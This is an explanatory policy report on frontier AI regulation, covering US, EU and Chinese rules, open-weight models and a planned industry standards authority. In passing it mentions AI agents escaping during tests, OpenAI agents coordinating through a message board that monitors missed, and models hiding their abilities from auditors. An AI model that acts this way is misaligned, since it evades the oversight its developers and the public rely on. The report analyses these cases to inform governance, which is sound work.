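OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in June over whether the government should be able to stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI's blueprint would make federal testing compulsory, but the testers could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic proposed a system similar to the one used in aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

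Anthropic's later draft bill was weaker. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and organisations would not need a licence to evaluate models. The draft would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

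In November, Dario Amodei proposed stricter rules in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan would go well beyond the state laws because the government could stop a company even if the company's own framework allowed it to continue.

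David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The usual worry is that rules keep out smaller rivals. If an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.01% for one earning $40 billion. Khan similarly says that the audits and federal tests in OpenAI's blueprint could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that reaches the frontier.

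One reply is that such rules can exempt small companies, as the state laws largely do. Another is that some of Amodei's proposals would hurt his own company. For example, a waiting period would most hurt the developer with the best new model, which is often Anthropic. In economic models of racing, a careful company also has an honest reason to want rules that bind its rivals.

Large companies could also capture regulation by getting a federal law mild enough to suit them and getting rid of the state laws they find inconvenient. The leaked bill and OpenAI's blueprint both carry this risk. The November plan carries much less, provided Congress enacts it and keeps the power to block training. Congress should judge each proposal by whether it could force the company that wrote it to do something against its will.

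### China's rules

China regulates AI services more directly than the United States does, though its binding rules deal mainly with the content chatbots produce. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

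National standards describe how companies can pass the assessment. TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, issued a technical document in 2024 that listed 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. In a second test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. In 2025 China turned the document into a national standard. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it.

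This is close to the numerical pass mark that Western standards for frontier models lack. The standard was easier to write because its tests measure answers to known questions, and the government had already decided which answers it wanted. A model could pass and still be very good at finding unknown flaws in software. The standard shows that a government can impose a common test quickly when it knows what it wants to measure.

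China deals with catastrophic risks mainly through guidance and promises. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but does not bind companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments that include red-teaming and transparency. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. It resembles the American companies' frameworks, but the laboratory is not among the leading companies in China's commercial market.

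GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, finds several similarities between Chinese and Western rules. Both sides worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. According to the article, TC260's framework has a special tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ operations, close to the American threshold. Incident reporting is another similarity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI.

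The binding laws have less in common:

| | EU | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office, for the strictest duties | Models trained above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for large companies | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| What is required | Assess risks and reduce them to a level the company can justify | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Security assessment, filing and control of content |
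| Who checks | AI Office | State authorities, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Cyberspace Administration |
| What a breach costs | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million or $3 million | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |
| Models used only inside a company | Disputed | Limited reporting | Mostly outside the 2023 measures |

The rules in the EU, US states and China are all hard to apply to unreleased models. China's 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they might not cover a Chinese agent that escaped during a test, though China's cybersecurity laws could still apply. Similarly, California's reporting rules may not have covered OpenAI's agents.

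### Can governments agree on one standard?

In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. The statement does not bind developers by itself, because each government would still have to pass a law and pay for its enforcement. In an earlier joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Three years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, and China's binding rules still concentrate on content. The declaration did help to start regular summits and a network of government testing institutes, so the 2026 statement may prove useful if it leads to shared tests.

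OpenAI wants a stronger arrangement. In a Financial Times article quoted by Lehane, Sam Altman proposed "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards", assesses risks impartially, and gives the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. A country that ignored the standards could lose access to the best American models, an incentive that most declarations lack.

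Such an incentive works only if access is valuable and reliable. According to CSIS, a US export control directive issued in June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Other governments may hesitate to build their economies around models that the US can withdraw. China is also unlikely to accept rules written in a forum led by its main rival, and it can offer other countries its own models, many of which are free to download.

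A narrower agreement between the United States and China looks more realistic. GCSP reports that in May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. The two countries would not have to accept each other's views on free speech or privacy, but they would have to agree on what to do about models that anyone can download.

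### Models that anyone can download

Openly downloadable models weaken every national rule because nobody can recall the copies. The AI Office could order OpenAI to switch off a dangerous model on OpenAI's servers in Europe, but an order to take down published weights would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

Users can also remove the safeguards. A Chinese company could publish a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, a programmer in Brazil could retrain it to comply, and a criminal in Canada could then use it to attack a hospital in France. China's rules on public services, California's rules on large developers and the EU's rules on model providers would each cover at most part of this sequence.

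The EU's rule for people who modify models is based mainly on computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone usually becomes the provider of a modified model only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. The original developer still has duties if its model poses a systemic risk, even if the model is open. However, the AI Office may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

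The American laws can miss capable models that were built cheaply, because they apply according to computing power and company revenue, and open developers have often found cheaper ways to build such models. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, though the experiments leading up to it probably cost far more. Michigan's unfinished bill would set a threshold of $5 million per model, apparently to cover such cases. The EU has more flexibility because it can designate a smaller model based on what the model can do.

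Banning open models would also take away major benefits. Researchers can examine them without a company's permission, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records abroad, and poorer countries can adapt them to local languages. Most open models add little to catastrophic risk, especially if equally capable ones are already available.

A sensible rule would focus on the decision to publish a model's weights, since that is the last chance to prevent harm. Developers could test the model with its safeguards removed, as a malicious user might run it, and keep the weights private if the model gave too much help with a biological weapon. The rule would need to apply in both the United States and China, because a single developer in either country could publish a model that the other country had judged too dangerous to release.

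## An industry standards authority, and what earlier self-regulation achieved

The laws in force mostly leave each developer to choose its own limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), an industry body that could write common limits. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

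### What the three companies are planning

On 24 September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. A Chinese summary of that story, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four tasks:

- **Tests before release:** SAFA would support outside testing of models before developers deploy them.
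- **Incident reports:** It would write rules on how developers report safety and security failures.
- **Existing promises:** It would spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- **Auditors:** It would set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could be the most useful. The White House accord calls for "robust internal controls", which could mean almost anything. SAFA could set requirements that an auditor can check, for example that a developer must monitor every training run in which a model can use tools and must investigate a serious alert within 30 minutes.

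Much remains undecided, including whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's testing centre (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) already does some of this work, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would set. SAFA's enforcement powers are also undefined, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and nobody has said what it would do if a member failed a test and launched anyway.

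Most of this comes from unnamed people:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body in July | His own published proposal |
| OpenAI is working on one with Anthropic and Google | OpenAI's public statement of 15 September |
| The name, tasks and timetable, and the lack of government oversight | People who spoke to The Information |
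| Candidates to run it, including the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan | The same reporting. The companies had not yet approached some of the candidates |
| A launch | No public announcement appears to have followed by 6 December |

The timetable is already a problem because the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably choose auditors before SAFA can certify any.

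### How federal oversight dropped out

Hassabis wanted the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes him as writing that industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. He preferred this to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

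The three companies first explored a partnership with the government. The White House drafted an executive order for one, but Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026) also reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

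If these accounts are right, the companies asked for a government role in SAFA and carried on when they could not get one, so they did not design it to escape oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for coordination on 12 September, so the plan was not simply a response to the publicity that followed.

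Zuckerberg and Huang then helped write the White House accord, which Trump signed five days after the news about SAFA. The accord gives each company its own auditor and creates no common body. The industry therefore has two plans for checking its work, and Meta and Nvidia have so far joined only the accord.

Federal oversight could still return. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that Amodei has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Trump could veto a bill, but a working standards body would give Congress a basis for legislation.

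### FINRA, and why brokers obey it

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join it. Its examiners inspect members, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled broker can no longer deal with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly because it had given them misleading information.

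The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot lawfully impose expulsion, FINRA's strongest penalty, without government oversight.

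SAFA would have no such penalty. If it expelled OpenAI, the company could keep selling ChatGPT. OpenAI might lose some customers from the embarrassment, but it might also gain a few weeks on rivals still waiting for test results.

FINRA's history is somewhat encouraging for SAFA's founders. Congress authorised brokers to regulate themselves in 1938, but until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining FINRA's predecessor. Most firms joined anyway because members could give one another better prices than they gave outsiders. A standards body can therefore begin with voluntary membership if joining is valuable enough and a regulator supervises the firms that stay out.

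Even with all these powers, FINRA's results are mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without noticing the largest Ponzi scheme in history, which the SEC missed too.

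### How nuclear operators watched one another

The nuclear industry relied more on peer pressure. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by December American utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US nuclear operator belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and rates the plant.

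INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but it has shared them at meetings of the companies' chief executives. A chief executive whose plant did badly faces peers who know it and have reason to be angry. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known history of INPO, called the operators "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

The utilities' own mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure, even if it never has an accident.

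American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, mainly because they spent less time shut down. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO was only partly responsible for these improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep reactors running.

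The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that INPO needed a regulator willing to close plants. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules or a public backlash for all. After the Hugging Face breach, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. But the utilities of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer from an Ohio utility could inspect a reactor in Georgia without learning anything that would help the Ohio utility take customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic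 would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete, so SAFA would probably need inspectors who work for none of its members.

### What happened at chemical plants without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept ten principles and work towards detailed codes on subjects such as pollution and the transport of chemicals. In the early years companies reported on their own progress. No outsider certified their claims, and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

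Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 study. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Some had joined Responsible Care and many had not. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. This kept large plants from looking dirty merely because of their size.

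Emissions fell across the industry, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and in the main results they improved more slowly. Members had also started out dirtier for their size, so they should have had more easy improvements to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expense to others.

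Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a later study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a separate study of accidents over the same years, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason the results were better for accidents than for pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, while legal pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may have learned from the programme how to prevent accidents but had little reason to spend money on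 cleaner air.

If that explanation is right, a voluntary SAFA could help with agents that escape from tests, because escapes disrupt the developer's own business. It would help less with criminals who misuse a model against strangers. The association did not require outside certification of Responsible Care members until the 2000s, about two decades after Bhopal.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA, as reported |
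|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of most brokers | Voluntary, but every US operator belongs | A condition of joining the trade association | Undecided |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and people from other plants | The companies themselves | Outside testers and certified auditors |
| Main pressure | Fines and expulsion | Other chief executives and insurance premiums | Reputation | Not set out |
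| Regulator behind it | SEC | NRC | None that enforced the programme | None |

SAFA's plan improves on early Responsible Care in its outside checks. But in the last two rows, it looks much more like Responsible Care than like FINRA, its model.

### What an audit of a frontier developer would involve

SAFA's value would depend heavily on the auditors it certified. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and many co-authors published the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. The proposal would have auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare the company's models and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

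An audit of a claim such as "we monitor our agents during dangerous tests" might go as follows:

1. **Define the claim:** The auditor and the company agree which models, tests and dates it covers.
2. **Get access:** The auditor sees the monitoring software, the records of past tests and the alerts, and interviews staff in private.
3. **Test the controls:** The auditor has an agent attempt something forbidden and sees whether the alert reaches a person.
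4. **Look for gaps:** The auditor compares the list of monitored tests with records of computing power, which would reveal a large test missing from the list.
5. **Report:** The auditor states what it found, what it could not examine and how confident it is.

Step four matters most when a company is careless or dishonest. If the company picks the records, it can leave out the worst ones, perhaps without meaning to. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach, they covered only one week in July, so they could not assess the missed warnings in May and June.

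Brundage and his co-authors therefore define four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is a limited review of particular systems over a fixed period, similar to the outside testing that some developers already commission. At higher levels, the auditor has more time and deeper access, and relies less on the company's word. At Level 4, checks would be continuous and could detect deliberate deception, making them strong enough to support an international treaty. Some of the methods needed for the top levels don't exist yet. Brundage and his co-authors recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

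Published levels would keep customers from making the common mistake of treating all independent audits as equally thorough. Without them, two companies could both announce that they had "passed an independent audit" when one auditor had spent three weeks reading documents and the other had spent six months inside the company.

Amodei proposed another kind of access in September. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, an arrangement he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators by November. An evaluator who was there every week could have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents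 used in May. But evaluators would need to rotate, because they may come to share the staff's point of view after working beside them for years.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please that client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

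The best experiment on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. In one randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The remaining plants picked and paid their own auditors as before. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and their plants then cut their pollution.

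SAFA could copy this system. Each member would pay into a common fund, and SAFA would assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. This would clearly improve on the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. Brundage's proposal also supports safeguards such as disclosing financial ties and making people wait before moving between auditors and developers.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out its assessments or what makes an assessor independent. An assessor that helped design a company's controls could therefore judge its own work. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them.

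Finding auditors with the right expertise is another problem. A good audit team would need accountants, who know how to examine records and controls, and AI researchers, who know how a model might hide its abilities. Desai notes that neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The developers are competing for many of the same researchers.

### What the auditor compares the company with

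A financial auditor can judge a company's accounts because accounting rules define revenue, debt and profit. Before the United States had common rules, companies could count the same sale in different ways, and even an honest auditor could do little about it. Audits of frontier AI developers have the same problem, because each developer sets its own limits.

An audit against a company's own limits is still useful, but it favours a company that promised little and kept its word over one that promised much more and narrowly fell short. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have the same weakness.

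Developers can let auditors in before a complete standard exists. Audits of companies' present claims would show which practices work, and SAFA could turn the best practices into requirements. Accounting developed in roughly this way, with auditors at work long before the rules were uniform. Developers may treat a successful audit of a weak promise as proof of safety, so auditors should state plainly in early reports that they have not judged whether the company's limits are strict enough.

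### Can insurers make a standard stick?

Nuclear plants with bad INPO ratings paid more for insurance, and AI insurers could create a similar incentive. An insurer that will have to pay for a failure has good reason to ask for tests before it sells a policy, charge careless companies more, and inspect its customers again later.

A small market of this kind already exists for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that began selling cover in 2025, links its insurance to certification against its own standard, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, announced in early 2026 that it had insured its voice agents through this scheme. Desai reports that the company and the main American accountants' association now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a security review that business customers often demand from software suppliers. The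 certification includes technical tests of agents every three months.

Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several large companies, including AIG and WR Berkley, sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 standard wording that lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI became available for ordinary business liability policies. Exclusions can also encourage safety if they lead customers to look for specialist cover that requires testing, but they may leave customers uninsured.

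Insurance suits everyday failures better than catastrophes. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds by mistake, an insurer can estimate the cost from thousands of similar cases and spread it over many customers. If criminals used a model to help them attack hospitals in 20 countries, claims would come from everywhere at once, and insurers would have no past losses to help them set the price. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, far less than it could owe after a disaster.

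Frontier developers can also operate without insurance. American law requires nuclear operators to carry it, so they cannot easily ignore their insurers' demands. A similar requirement for frontier developers would give insurers much more influence, though the government would probably have to cover the largest losses, as it does in part for nuclear accidents. For now, insurance is helping to spread a standard among companies that sell AI agents but has had little visible effect on frontier models.

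### What large buyers can demand

Large buyers can act faster than insurers because they don't need to predict losses. For example, in the 2000s Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies agreed on a common security standard and imposed it through the contracts that let shops accept cards. A shop that ignores the standard can have to pay charges and can lose the right to take cards. Those contracts, rather than laws, give the standard most of its force.

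Cloud companies could play a similar role in AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to other developers' models, and could refuse to list any model without a SAFA audit. That would reach many developers that never joined, although people could still download open models elsewhere. It would also let Google help decide which of its competitors could use an important sales channel.

Governments are the other obvious candidates. In December 2025 the White House told federal agencies to put terms in their contracts requiring language models to be truthful and politically neutral. The instruction shows that governments can use procurement to impose a common requirement on several leading developers within months. Similar terms could require an external audit, though this instruction did not concern catastrophic risk.

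A powerful customer can also push for fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Government procurement can therefore spread a safety standard only when the government wants one.

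Private buyers mostly want protection for themselves, so their demands are a promising way to make products reliable but a weak way to keep everyone else safe, unless a government adds a clause that covers other people.

### Cartels, small firms and conflicts of interest

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who should draft them, who gets a say and who benefits. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has an interest in how those questions are answered.

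The worry has a precedent in the US National Electrical Code, a successful safety standard that gave established companies a chance to keep out a rival. In 1980 the committee that maintains the code considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the change at its annual meeting. Members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law could apply to this kind of manipulation.

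Competition law limits what SAFA could do. Rivals may usually agree on how to test a product if the standard has a real safety purpose and the process is fair. An agreement to delay launches is much riskier, because a court could see it as a plan to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards body may have to pay, but only if the body is open, balances different interests and allows appeals. SAFA would therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to admit its critics. The law does not protect participating companies.

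Supporters can reply that SAFA is partly meant to slow competition. When every developer is rushing, a limit that binds them all can leave both the public and the developers better off. But this applies only to limits on danger. A rule that every member must charge at least $20 a month would also slow competition without making anyone safer. SAFA's staff could distinguish the two kinds of rule by publishing the risk that each requirement is meant to reduce.

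Smaller firms fear the expense as well as exclusion. Desai warns that assurance will leave gaps if small developers cannot afford it, and wants requirements to match the risk. SAFA could do this by basing its rules on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless chatbot would have no obligations to it. Companies with a dangerous model would need the full audit whatever their size, and the common fund could pay part of the cost. FINRA already regulates small firms, which make up most of its members and have reserved seats on its board.

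The hardest objection to answer is that a rule written by the leading company may preserve its lead, even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Senator Bernie Sanders rejects voluntary industry standards altogether and wants binding international rules, according to eNCA.

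An industry can fund and advise a standards body without controlling it. Brokers pay for FINRA, but people from outside the industry hold a majority on its board. SAFA would find such people harder to recruit, since few experts on frontier models have no connection with a developer. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR relies on developers for access to their models, and Christiano would help set rules for OpenAI. Both know the subject unusually well, so SAFA might do better to publish such ties and recuse advisers from decisions about companies they are close to than to exclude them.

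Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders could address this criticism without waiting for Congress by signing contracts that let SAFA publish failed audits and collect large fines from members that release a model before fixing a serious fault. Competition lawyers would need to check the terms, and companies outside SAFA would not be bound by them. But the founders would have accepted a penalty they could not cancel on their own, which none of them has done in its safety framework.
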